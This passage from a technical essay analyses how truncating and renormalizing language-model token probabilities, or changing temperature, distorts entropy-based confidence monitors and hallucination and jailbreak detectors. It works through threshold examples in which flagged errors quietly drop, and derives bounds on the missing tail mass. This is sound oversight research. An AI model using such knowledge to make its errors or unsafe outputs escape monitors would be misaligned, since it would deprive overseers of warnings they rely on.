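The experiment is also a weak test of truncation. Testoni and Calixto describe changing only the temperature, so top-p presumably stayed at 0.9 in both runs, leaving no untruncated run against which to compare disagreement. They also shuffled the answer options before each response, which can make responses disagree even when the decoder always picks the top token, because models are sensitive to the order of options. A monitor that repeats an identical prompt wouldn't have this source of variation.

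Temperature mattered more in Lamb and colleagues' reading-comprehension results, where one model's score was clearly better at 0.5 than at 1.0. Semantic entropy's sensitivity to decoding seems to depend on the model and the task, so the clinical result doesn't justify ignoring decoding settings elsewhere.

### A fixed alarm threshold under new settings

To see how settings affect a monitor, suppose it flags any answer whose deciding token has a renormalized entropy of at least 1 bit. The operator chose this threshold using a list of 20 tokens and a temperature of 1. The table divides 1,000 invented answers into four types and gives the entropy for each type under three settings. The answers are the same under all three, and the interface reports probabilities after applying temperature.

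| Probabilities at the deciding token | Answers | Wrong | k = 20, T = 1 | k = 5, T = 1 | k = 20, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens with 10% each | 50 | 30 | 3.32 | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| One with 70%, fifteen with 2% each | 100 | 40 | 2.05 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 150 | 45 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| 95%, 5% | 700 | 35 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Under the original settings, the monitor flags 300 answers and catches 115 of the 150 errors. With a list of five tokens, it flags 200 answers and catches 75 errors. With a temperature of 0.7, it flags only 50 and catches 30, so it misses 120 errors instead of 35. Someone who sees flags fall from 300 to 50 could easily conclude that the model has improved.

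An operator who knows about the change could restore all the original flags in both cases by lowering the threshold to 0.5 bits, but this wouldn't restore the ranking of answers by uncertainty. With five tokens listed, the second type of answer looks more certain than the third, although it looked less certain before. If reviewers have time for only 150 answers and take the most uncertain first, they catch 70 errors under the original settings. With the shorter list they catch about 60, because they see answers of the third type instead of the second.

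A more extreme tail can defeat any threshold. To flag position A after a top-20 cut, the monitor would have to flag almost everything.

A threshold chosen with a short list or a low temperature will cause the opposite error, extra alarms, when the list gets longer or the temperature rises. Operators are more likely to notice this error because somebody has to review the extra cases.

### What a detector can learn from a distorted signal

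The evidence supports the view that confidence monitors can remain useful despite truncation. A detector can work without the model's true entropy if it has a signal that tends to differ between right and wrong answers, and truncated probabilities can provide one. If the distortion is the same in training and in use, the detector can learn what a suspicious pattern looks like under that distortion.

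Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT with lists of several lengths:

| Logprobs per token | Overall macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 |
| 5 | 63.5 |
| 10 | 65.8 |
| 15 | 66.1 |
| 20 | 67.0 |

The score was only 3.5 points lower with five logprobs than with 20, even though a list of five can leave out several times as much probability. Moslonka and Garnier likewise found that their AUC stopped improving at about eight to ten logprobs. Longer lists evidently bring diminishing returns for detection.

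But the HALT results come from a separate detector for each list length, so they don't show what would happen to a detector trained on 20 logprobs if the interface began to return five. The detector's renormalized entropies would fall, 15 of its inputs would be missing, and the values used to fill the gaps would be unlike its training data.

Switching the model does cause a large drop. Shapiro and colleagues applied the detector trained on Llama-3.1-8B to logprobs from Qwen2.5-7B, and its macro-F1 fell from 67.0 to 54.0. The detector trained on Qwen fell from 62.7 to about 51 on Llama's logprobs, close to the 50.7 expected from random guessing in proportion to the labels. The labeled responses were the same for both models, so the text can't explain the drop. The two models' probabilities must follow different patterns, even though both lists had 20 entries and were processed the same way.

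Macro-F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so choosing a new threshold for the second model, without retraining the network, might remove part of the drop. The published figures don't show how much of the drop comes from each. Training a new detector takes 10 to 25 minutes on one GPU, but it also requires labeled responses and an interface that returns logprobs for text the model didn't write.

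The inner-layer detectors are at least as model-specific. TriLens has 84 inputs for Qwen2.5-7B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B, so the same classifier can't accept data from both. The jailbreak scores need a direction for each model, because harmful prompts are associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but rising entropy in Gemma. Using Llama's direction on Gemma would lower the average AUC of Kendall's τ from 0.796 to 0.204. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model further could also change the direction.

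Researchers have done more testing on changes of subject matter. When Yang and colleagues trained TriLens on one dataset and tested it on another, its average AUC was 0.848, well above the earlier detector's 0.738. That is a good result for new questions put to the same model, but it doesn't show how TriLens would perform under new decoding options.

Moslonka and Garnier ran the most direct test of temperature. They lowered the sampling temperature of Falcon-3-10B from 1.0 to 0.6, and the AUC changed by less than one point. The software computed the logprobs from raw logits in both cases, so temperature affected which text the model wrote but didn't rescale the probabilities for a given text. The result is reassuring for monitors that receive raw logprobs, but it doesn't extend to interfaces that report processed values, where the same change would sharpen every distribution. AUC also measures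 only ranking, so an old threshold may stop working even if the AUC barely changes.

A new provider could return a shorter list, report processed instead of raw values, and use different default settings, all at once. None of these studies moved a trained detector from one provider to another or kept a threshold fixed while shortening the list.

The list-length test would need no new text from the model. A list of the top 20 logprobs contains the top five, so a researcher could score the same saved answers with each list, using the same detector and threshold. The researcher could then count the errors that the monitor catches with 20 logprobs but misses with five.

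## Is the full distribution the right standard of comparison?

Calling truncation a distortion assumes that the full distribution p, at temperature 1, is the correct baseline. The main argument for this is that p is the estimate training produced. An operator could reply that the deployed system never samples from p, so the truncated distribution q describes it better. Some researchers also argue that much of the tail is an artefact of training and architecture. If so, removing it could improve the estimate.

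### The raw distribution as the model's own estimate

Developers train a base model to minimize its log loss, the average of −log p(v), where v is the token that actually comes next. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose one token follows a phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A model that assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.61 nats, while one that assigns 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.76 nats.

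Truncation does badly by this standard because the loss is infinite whenever the actual token is in the tail, where q is zero. When the actual token is among those kept, renormalization lowers the loss by −log a, which is only 0.05 nats if truncation removes 5% of the probability.

A milder test compares the missing mass with how often the actual token falls in the tail. If the model assigns 5% of its probability to the tail and 5% of actual tokens fall there, the tail represents real uncertainty, and truncation hides it. If only 1% fall there, the kept tokens should have a total probability of 99%, which is closer to the 100% they have under q than to the 95% they have under p. Whether truncation hurts the estimate is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models and kinds of text.

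A model can match the frequencies in text and still be wrong about the world. If a fifth of web pages named Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that matched them perfectly would be wrong 20% of the time. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) note in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that it is unclear what the "true" distribution of natural language means, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. Training on instructions and preferences moves p away from the frequencies in human text, so the argument from log loss is strongest for base models.

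### The truncated distribution as a forecast of the output

For an overseer who wants to know what a deployed system will write next, q is the right standard, provided it is computed with the decoder's own settings. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins "My name". GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 96%. Under top-p with a threshold of 0.95, "is" passes the threshold alone, so the system always writes it and never writes "was", even though the raw distribution includes "was" as a possibility. Anyone can check such a forecast by running the system many times and counting how often each word appears.

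The forecast fails if the readout and the decoder use different rules. For example, renormalizing the 20 logprobs an interface returns doesn't give the sampling probabilities of a system that samples from the whole vocabulary or uses top-p. The forecast also holds only for the current settings. If an operator raised the threshold to 0.99, other words could follow "My name" again, and only the raw distribution shows which ones.

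A correct forecast of the output can also say nothing about doubt, as with the 100% that greedy decoding gives every token it picks.

### The tail as a hedge

Hewitt and colleagues argue that training pushes models to put some probability on words that could never come next. A model that gives an observed word almost no probability suffers an enormous loss, and it can't know exactly which words are impossible in each context. It therefore does better by spreading a little probability over everything. They write the model's distribution as a mixture,

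p = λp\* + (1 − λ)u,

where p\* is the true distribution, u is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. They see truncation as "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the words that have some probability under p\*.

If the model's distribution is a mixture of the true distribution and a uniform one, truncation can improve a confidence readout. Suppose the true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model gives 95% weight to this distribution and 5% to a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens. The true entropy is 1.30 bits, but the model's is 2.30 bits. Keeping the top 20 tokens and renormalizing restores the probabilities almost exactly and brings the entropy back to 1.30 bits.

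But the same p could also arise without hedging, if thousands of rare continuations were possible and together came up 5% of the time. The correct entropy would then be 2.30 bits, and truncation would remove a full bit of it. The model's probabilities are identical in the two cases, so we can only tell them apart by comparing those probabilities with real text.

Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the mixture with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of five-word phrases. Without smoothing, its text was locally coherent. When they mixed in a uniform distribution, the text became nonsense soon after the first word that the counts didn't support. This shows the harm that smoothing can do, but they had added the smoothing themselves. For neural models, they call the mixture an idealized assumption. Their theory also assumes that high-entropy distributions contain less smoothing,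 which they call probably their "most tenuous assumption".

Even under the account in "Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing", hedging can explain only a small tail. The paper suggests 0.8 as an example of the lowest value λ can take, which limits the uniform part to 20%. At position A, 49,999 tokens share half the probability, so most of that tail would have to represent real alternatives. The paper also distinguishes generating text from scoring it. A generator should produce only good text, but a scorer has to give poor text some probability to rank it. Confidence readouts are closer to scoring, so a rule that improves the writing may not improve the readout.

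Common truncation rules also remove more than hedging would justify. If hedging spread 5% of the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, each would get 0.0001%. Top-p at 0.95 can discard a token with a probability of 4%, 40,000 times as much.

### The softmax bottleneck

The model's output layer may also cause errors in the tail. GPT-2 small computes about 50,000 logits from an activation with only 768 entries, so it can't set each logit independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) formalizes this limit using a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If the rank exceeds the number of entries in the activation by more than one, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context.

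Finlayson and colleagues use a bound on such errors to explain why truncation works. Suppose the model always gives each token at least a fraction c of its true probability. If a token can't come next, the true probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1. The model therefore gives those tokens a total of at least c, which leaves at most 1 − c for the impossible token. A rule that keeps only tokens to which the model assigns a probability above 1 − c will never keep an impossible one.

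The theorem needs either a high threshold or a very accurate model. If c is 0.9, the threshold must be 10%. Hewitt and colleagues mention a threshold of 0.03%, which would require the model to give every token at least 99.97% of its true probability. The theorem also doesn't justify discarding the tokens below the threshold. Finlayson and colleagues point out that any threshold removes some tokens that really could come next.

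Their toy example shows that the more likely of two tokens can be the spurious one. A model with a three-token vocabulary and a single-entry activation assigns the tokens probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%. They assume that training has minimized the log loss and that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's. Under these assumptions, the true distribution could be 0%, 70% and 30%, so the 33% token might be impossible, but no allowed distribution gives zero to the 17% token. Top-k with k = 2 would keep the 33% token and discard the 17% token, which must be possible.

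The more recent *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that an output layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens, even if its weights are random. Any unavoidable error from the bottleneck is therefore mainly in the tail, but this doesn't support renormalization. If the probabilities of the top tokens are accurate, so is their sum, and so is the missing mass. Dividing the top probabilities by a would then make them too high, even if the model distributes the missing mass wrongly among the tail tokens.

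A model that can represent the right probabilities may still not learn them. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that an activation with two entries is enough to give the top token its correct probability, whatever the vocabulary size. But they argue that the bottleneck interferes with training. The gradient, or correction signal, starts with one value per token and has to pass back through the narrow output layer. In five model families, this step removed 95% to 99% of the gradient's size and turned some of the rest into noise on tokens that had mattered little.

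Godey and Artzi built an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol, to separate what a model can learn from what it can represent. Their model could represent the language but learned it less well as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 symbols, it failed at every learning rate they tried. The experiment makes training errors in large vocabularies plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the tail of a working model's distribution comes from such errors.

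### Entropy calibration over whole texts

The evidence so far concerns single positions. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, test the raw distribution over whole texts. They call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. This means the model assigns its own text the same log probability, on average, as it assigns human text. If its entropy is 3 nats per token and its log loss on human text is 2.5, its entropy is too high.

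In the experiments, base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. On human text, log loss stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. In text the models wrote themselves, entropy started near that log loss and then rose, so the gap between the two grew with length.

Cao and colleagues attribute the growth in entropy to accumulated errors. In training, a model always continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own output, including its mistakes. In their simplified explanation, a model writes normally until it produces a token that appeared only once in its training data, and then derails. If the chance of this is small and constant at each step, average entropy rises roughly in proportion to length.

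This toy model also predicts how much larger models should help. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. The chance of producing a once-seen token then shrinks with the amount of training data m as m^(1/α − 1). When α is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero, because more data keeps introducing new rare items. The table compares the predicted exponents with the measured ones, which relate calibration error to model size:

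| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

In the newer families, a model ten times as large would have about 26% less calibration error on prose and 55% less on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference on prose. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the link with α. Still, the slow improvement on prose may explain why developers truncate large models about as much as small ones.

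Truncation and low temperature stop the growth in entropy but also reduce diversity, which Cao and colleagues measure by log loss on human text. A model with a low log loss gives reasonable probability to the full range of things people write. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8, entropy fell but log loss rose. Instruction tuning had a similar effect in most model families and left the largest models with too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception, and they suspect a fault in the tokenizer setup was the cause.

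Sharpening the raw distribution increased log loss, which suggests that the raw distribution is the better estimate of human text. The rise in entropy shows why sampling from it can still produce incoherent text. Giving unlikely tokens slightly too much probability has little effect when the model scores a finished text, but over hundreds of sampling steps it gives the model many chances to go off course. High entropy after that point may be accurate, because the model is continuing text unlike anything it was trained on. That entropy would be useful for detecting incoherent output.

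Very low entropy wasn't a sign of quality either. The lowest-entropy texts from Qwen2.5-14B were repetitive or copied from the training data. One, at 0.07 nats per token, reproduced an encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure scores each token v by

(1 + α) log p(v) − αF(v),

where F(v) is the expected entropy of the rest of the text after v, and α is now a weight fitted at each step. Two tokens with a probability of 1% can then get different treatment, depending on whether they lead to coherent text. The procedure is impractical, since it needs a separate predictor for every token at every step. But it suggests that the tail contains both useful and harmful tokens, which a rule based only on current probability can't tell apart.

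### How often low-ranked tokens are right

If the tail were mostly an artefact, low-ranked tokens should be correct less often than their probabilities imply. In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) collected relevant data by feeding a small Qwen2.5 model the reference solutions to grade-school math problems, one token at a time. At each step, they recorded the probability of the model's top token and the rank of the token that came next in the solution.

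When the top token had more than 80% of the probability, the reference token ranked first 90.7% of the time and second only 3.9% of the time. Any one low-ranked token is therefore very likely to be wrong. But the reference token ranked third or lower 5.4% of the time, more often than it ranked second. Keeping only the top two tokens would give the reference token zero probability at about one in 19 of these steps, even though they were the model's most confident.

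If a model is well calibrated, a token with a probability of 2% should be wrong 98% of the time, so a low success rate doesn't by itself show that the model overrates the tail. To test for that, each rank's success rate has to be compared with its average probability. Li and colleagues found that the logarithms of the two followed a roughly straight line. With perfect calibration, the two values would be equal at every rank and the line would have a slope of one. The slope was closer to one for creative writing than for mathematics, so the case for treating the tail as an artefact may be weaker in open-ended text, where the tail is largest.

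The reference solutions also understate how often low-ranked tokens are acceptable, because each problem has only one reference text and a different but valid wording counts as an error.

When even the top token has a low probability, many continuations may be valid, or the model may lack the knowledge to continue. Li and colleagues conclude that in reasoning tasks, very low confidence usually reflects a lack of knowledge. When they sampled at random only at the least confident steps and took the majority answer, accuracy didn't improve. Sampling at steps where the top token had a probability of 30% to 60% helped most.

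One of their decoding rules therefore takes the top token whenever its probability is below 30%, which improved the answers of smaller models. The same rule would badly mislead an overseer who reads the renormalized probabilities, because it turns any top-token probability below 30% into 100% at the steps where the model is most likely to be wrong. Even if the discarded tokens are all bad choices, their total probability was a useful warning.

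### Choosing the reference

The right standard depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer forecasting a system's output needs the distribution its decoder samples from, with every setting applied. An overseer checking which continuations are possible under the model needs the raw distribution. An overseer judging how likely an answer is to be right needs the observed share of correct answers, which neither distribution provides without testing.

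The three can be far apart. In Sneiderman's test on science questions, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 91% confidence but only 39% accuracy. Suppose it gives exactly 91% to one letter on a new question of this kind, and the system uses top-p with a threshold of 0.9 at temperature 1:

| What the overseer wants to know | Reference | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system give this letter if asked again? | Truncated distribution | 100% |
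| How much probability does the model give it? | Raw distribution | 91% |
| How likely is it to be right? | Accuracy on similar questions | about 39% |

Truncation adds 9 percentage points to the apparent confidence, but the confidence was already 52 points too high before truncation. In this case, recovering the full distribution would do little to help an overseer judge whether the answer is correct, and checking the model's confidence against known answers would help much more.

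## Which measures of uncertainty survive truncation?

Truncating a list of tokens doesn't change the raw probabilities of the tokens that remain. Truncation therefore doesn't affect any measure that uses only listed tokens, as long as nobody renormalizes the probabilities. Shannon entropy also depends on the unlisted tokens, but the listed raw probabilities still limit how large the error can be.

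The proofs below use four quantities: k, the number of listed tokens; V, the vocabulary size; ε, the missing mass; and p_k, the smallest raw probability on the list. We assume that the list holds the k most likely tokens, so no unlisted token has a probability above p_k.

### Ranks and log-odds

Neither renormalization nor temperature can move one token past another, so the ranks of the listed tokens never change.

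The log-odds between two listed tokens u and v are log(p(u)/p(v)), the difference between their logprobs. Renormalization does not change them because it divides both probabilities by the retained mass, a, which cancels in the ratio. Temperature multiplies them by 1/T, so odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 at T = 0.5. Anyone who knows T can recover the original log-odds by multiplying by T, even from a truncated list.

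A forced choice between two labels depends only on their log-odds. If d is the log-odds of "yes" over "no", the share of "yes" in their combined probability is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Truncation doesn't change this share if it keeps both labels.

The log-odds between the top two tokens can also serve as a confidence score. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that changing the temperature multiplies every such score by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the score ranks a classifier's predictions. The same is true of the highest logit, but users can't recover it from logprobs, which equal the logits minus an unknown amount that varies by position.

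Like the margin, this score depends only on the two most likely tokens. Even on the full distribution, it therefore ranks position A (one token at 50% and 49,999 sharing the rest evenly) as far more certain than position B (60%, 30% and 10%). The odds of the top token against the second are about 50,000 to 1 at A and 2 to 1 at B.

### Top-1 probability and missing mass

Truncation always keeps the most likely token, so truncation alone changes neither its raw probability p₁ nor the min-entropy, −log p₁. Renormalization divides both p₁ and the gap between the top two probabilities by a, the total probability of the kept tokens, which lowers min-entropy by log(1/a). A reader who knows a can reverse all three changes, but a can't be calculated from the renormalized list alone.

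A renormalized list does contain a little information about the missing mass. Let q_k be its smallest entry. The missing mass is largest if every unlisted token is as likely as the last listed one, which gives

ε ≤ (V − k)q_k / (1 + (V − k)q_k).

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* that this maximum is also the greatest total variation distance between any two distributions that fit the same renormalized list. With raw logprobs, the greatest distance is at most ε, and it is exactly ε for a typical vocabulary.

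They computed both quantities at 3,200 positions for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model they had fine-tuned on math problems. With 20 tokens listed, the average was 0.176 for raw logprobs and 0.908 for scores without the normalizing constant. With 100 tokens, the average for scores without the constant was still 0.809. Renormalized lists therefore left the missing mass almost undetermined, while raw lists gave it exactly.

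The 0.176 also means the top 20 tokens left out 17.6% of the probability on average. Shapiro and colleagues found only 0.3% to 5% missing in their 12 models, so a user can't safely assume a typical value of ε for a new model or task.

### The sum of squared probabilities

Collision entropy is −log Σ p(v)². Let S be the sum of squares over the listed tokens only. Each unlisted token has a probability of at most p_k, so the unlisted squares add up to

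Σ p(v)² ≤ p_k Σ p(v) = ε·p_k.

S is therefore too low by at most ε·p_k. At position A, with 20 tokens listed, this bound is about five millionths, and S is 0.25, which gives the correct collision entropy of 2.00 bits. Renormalizing first would multiply S by 1/a², as Srivastava's proof shows, and this factor is almost 4 at A.

A tiny error in the sum can still cause a large error in the entropy if the sum is tiny too. If all of 50,000 tokens are equally likely, the squared probabilities of 20 of them add up to 8 billionths, which gives an entropy of 26.9 bits, well above the maximum of 15.6. The remedy is to add the smallest amount the tail could contribute, which is ε²/(V − k). The tail contributes this amount when it is perfectly even, as it is in this example, so the correction gives the correct 15.6 bits.

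The same argument works for every Rényi entropy of order α above 1, where the tail contributes at most ε·p_k^(α−1) to the sum of p(v)^α. This bound shrinks as α rises. As α falls toward 1, the order of Shannon entropy, the bound approaches ε, however small p_k is.

An overseer could avoid the problem by using collision entropy instead of Shannon entropy, but the two measures can differ on which of two distributions is more spread out. Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations and compared the word frequencies in texts of 13,000 words. The last generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the original model, yet its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, because collision entropy depends mostly on how frequent the most common words are.

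### An interval for Shannon entropy

The tail-bucket entropy treats all unlisted tokens as one:

H_b = −Σ p(v) log p(v) − ε log ε, with the sum running over the listed tokens.

Merging outcomes can't raise any entropy of positive order, as Sason shows, so H_b is a lower bound. By the earlier decomposition, the full entropy is H = H_b + εH(t), where t(v) = p(v)/ε is the distribution within the tail. Two facts limit H(t):

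1. The tail has V − k tokens, so H(t) is at most log(V − k). It reaches this value when the tail is even.
2. No unlisted token has a probability above p_k, so t(v) is at most p_k/ε and every tail token has a surprise of at least log(ε/p_k). H(t) is the average surprise, so it can't be lower than that. If ε is smaller than p_k, this logarithm is negative and zero is the better limit.

Together they give

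H_b + ε·max(0, log(ε/p_k)) ≤ H ≤ H_b + ε·log(V − k).

At position A, H_b is only about 1.0 bit, while the true entropy is 8.8 bits. Since ε is 0.4998 and p_k is 0.00001, ε/p_k is 49,980, exactly the number of unlisted tokens. Both limits therefore add the same 7.8 bits to H_b, and both equal the true entropy. No unlisted token can have a probability above 0.00001, so 49,980 of them can hold a total of 0.4998 only if each has exactly that probability.

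The first correction matters even when only the lower limit is needed. In the earlier example of 100 equally likely tokens, renormalizing the top 20 lowered the entropy from 6.64 bits to 4.32. The tail bucket gives only 1.59 bits, because it treats the missing 80% of the probability as a single token. Adding 0.8 × log₂ 80, or 5.06 bits, brings the lower limit to 6.64. Without this correction, a tail bucket can therefore make a model look even more certain than renormalization does.

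The interval is usually wider than in these two cases. With 5% of the probability missing, a smallest listed probability of 0.1% and a vocabulary of 150,000, the tail adds between 0.28 and 0.86 bits to H_b. It adds the lower amount if 50 tokens share the tail equally, and the upper amount if all the unlisted tokens do. Narrowing the interval requires a longer list or some other information about the tail.

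At many positions the interval is so narrow that the choice of method hardly matters. Moslonka and Garnier examined 180,000 tokens written by Mistral-Small and found that, with ten tokens listed, the median missing mass was below 0.01%. With so little mass missing, the tail adds less than 0.002 bits, and even the renormalized entropy is off by less than 0.004 bits. An analyst can compute the interval's width at each position and set aside the positions where it is too wide to support a conclusion.

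Averaging the intervals' lower limits and upper limits separately over a text gives an interval for the text's average entropy.

### The bound in AdaKP

*AdaKP* (Meng, Zhao and Run, 2026) derives a simpler bound for a system that selects hints for a model learning to solve competition math problems. The system scores a hint by how much it lowers the model's average next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens of an answer. It computes this entropy from the renormalized probabilities of 20 candidate tokens at each position.

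They start from the earlier formula for the entropy loss, h(ε) + ε(H(t) − H(q)). Since H(t) is at most log V and H(q) is at least zero,

H(p) − H(q) ≤ ε log V + h(ε).

This bound depends only on ε and the vocabulary size. With 5% of the probability missing and a vocabulary of 150,000, the error can be up to 1.15 bits. The two-sided interval also uses the listed probabilities, and it is 0.58 bits wide in the example where the smallest listed probability is 0.1%.

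The earlier majorization proof shows that the renormalized entropy of a true top-20 list can't exceed the full entropy for any ε. Meng and colleagues state that it could when ε is large, but their example combines a nearly even list with a single, very likely token in the tail. A true top-20 list would include that token.

But they are right to be cautious about ranking. They calculate that the first term of the bound alone is about 0.6 nats (0.86 bits), which is more than the typical difference between two hints, so the bound doesn't guarantee that truncation preserves the order of the hints.

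A direct test of the ranking of the hints, on 240 problems, measured how much accuracy changed when each hint was left out. Truncated entropy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with this change, compared with 0.41 and 0.53 for two scores based only on the top token's logprob. Truncated entropy was therefore the most useful of the three in this test, even though truncation distorts it and doesn't affect the other two.

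The advantage is uncertain because the 95% intervals for 0.68 and 0.53 overlap. The paper also gives equivalent formulas for the two top-token scores, so it must omit some detail of the definitions or the test that explains why their results differ.

### Keeping a value and keeping an order

Applying the same increasing function to every score can change all the values, but it preserves their ranking and therefore the AUC. If the function differs between cases, the ranking can change.

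Temperature applies a single function when there are only two options, because the top probability then determines the other one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that in this case scaling never changes the ranking. With three or more options, the result also depends on how the others share the remaining probability. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three:

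| Logits | Top-1 probability, T = 1 | Top-1 probability, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 57.6% | 41.1% |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 51.2% | 42.8% |

The first case is more certain at T = 1 and the second at T = 3. Any two cases change order like this if their scores cross between the two temperatures. The paper suggests that reversals affect only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, those whose scores are exactly equal at the chosen temperature, but that counts only the pairs that cross at exactly that temperature. Reversals can easily happen with large vocabularies, as positions A and B showed earlier.

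Researchers who compare confidence scores have to account for the scale of the logits. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that rescaling the logits can make a softmax-based score look better or worse without changing the classifier's accuracy.

Renormalization can also reverse a ranking, because the retained mass differs between cases. Raw lists are enough to order two positions by Shannon entropy whenever their entropy intervals don't overlap. The intervals for A and B are very narrow, at about 8.8 and 1.3 bits, so 20 tokens are enough to order them correctly.

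Rounding can also destroy a ranking by creating ties. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that 65% to 94% of confidence scores from two models' token probabilities were above 0.99. Many became identical when rounded to four decimal places. Dividing the scores' log-odds by a fitted temperature of 1.9 to 6.8 before rounding spread them out. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised the share of cases that a rule could accept at a 5% error rate from 0–5% to 63–75%. With unrounded scores and exact thresholds, the temperature changed neither the ranking nor which cases a rule could accept.

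A fixed threshold is most sensitive to truncation when many scores lie close to it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JuDi*, studied a system in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. The system accepts drafted tokens at positions where the KL divergence between the two models' distributions is below a threshold. The table gives the accuracy on grade-school math problems when they computed the divergence from different numbers of tokens:

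| Threshold | Full vocabulary | Top 200 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87.50% | 86.38% | 86.00% |
| 0.6 | 85.50% | 86.05% | 85.62% |
| 0.8 | 83.12% | 83.49% | 83.62% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the loss at the 0.3 threshold to the many divergences near that value, where small errors flip many decisions. The system accepted about 13.4 tokens per round with all three versions, so truncation presumably changed which tokens passed rather than how many. However, the truncated versions did slightly better at the higher thresholds, though some of these small differences may be due to chance.

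### Recalibrating truncated scores

An analyst can recalibrate top-1 probabilities without the rest of the distribution. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) does this for 45 public models. It replaces each top-1 probability p with g(p), where g is a fitted two-parameter curve, and multiplies all the other probabilities by (1 − g(p))/(1 − p) so that the total stays at one. The improvement in log loss is

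log(g(p)/p) if the top token was right, and log((1 − g(p))/(1 − p)) if it was wrong.

The formula uses only the top token's probability, p, and whether that token was right, so a list with one raw probability is enough. If a model always gives its top token 90% and is right 75% of the time, replacing 90% with 75% lowers the average log loss by 0.09 nats. The method keeps the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities fixed, so it can't detect or correct errors in those ratios.

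A curve like this usually preserves the ranking of cases. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted similar curves to the confidence that small models stated in their answers. All 22 curves were increasing, so a rule that accepts answers above a threshold could accept the same sets of answers before and after recalibration.

Temperature scaling over the whole vocabulary needs more information, because its denominator includes the sum of p(v)^(1/T) over the unlisted tokens. For T below 1, this sum is at most ε·p_k^(1/T − 1), which is usually negligible. For T above 1, the sum is at least this bound and can be as large as (V − k)^(1 − 1/T)·ε^(1/T).

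Suppose a list drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens shows one token at 80% and fifteen at 1% each, leaving 5% of the probability to unlisted tokens. At T = 0.5, the top token's probability must be between 99.7% and 99.8%. At T = 2, it could be anywhere from 1.7% to 30.9%. A truncated list is therefore good enough for sharpening a distribution but not for flattening it, which is the correction overconfident models need.

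Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, tested a method that adjusts mainly the top of the distribution but keeps the tail. They used a classifier that sorts images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Their method works in three steps:

1. A small network takes the two highest probabilities for an image and produces an increasing curve for that image.
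2. The method applies the curve to the 100 largest logits. It multiplies the other 900 by a fixed number and, if necessary, shifts them all down by the same amount to keep them below the top 100.
3. Softmax turns all 1,000 adjusted logits into probabilities.

They fitted the method on 25,000 images and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Method | Expected calibration error | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|
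| No recalibration | 12.80% | – |
| Temperature scaling | 3.97% | – |
| Curve on the top 100 logits | 0.41% | 76 seconds |
| Curve on all 1,000 logits | 0.39% | 725 seconds |

Restricting the curve to 100 logits barely worsened calibration, but Zhan and Shen kept the other 900 in the softmax denominator. They explain that renormalizing over the top 100 would fit a different distribution from the one in use, and that the loss would be undefined whenever the correct class was not among them.

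The result doesn't directly apply to users of a language model's interface. The method needs every logit to compute the denominator. It also adjusts a tenth of the classes individually, whereas 20 tokens are 0.04% of a vocabulary of 50,000.

The method preserves the order of the classes for each image, but it can change which of two images looks more certain, which can be useful. On another dataset, CIFAR-100, Zhan and Shen compared images whose top logit was between 10 and 11. The uncalibrated classifier was overconfident by 18.1 percentage points on the half with the smaller gap between the top two probabilities, and by only 4.3 points on the other half. A single curve for all images can't correct the two halves differently.

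### Which summaries survive which operation

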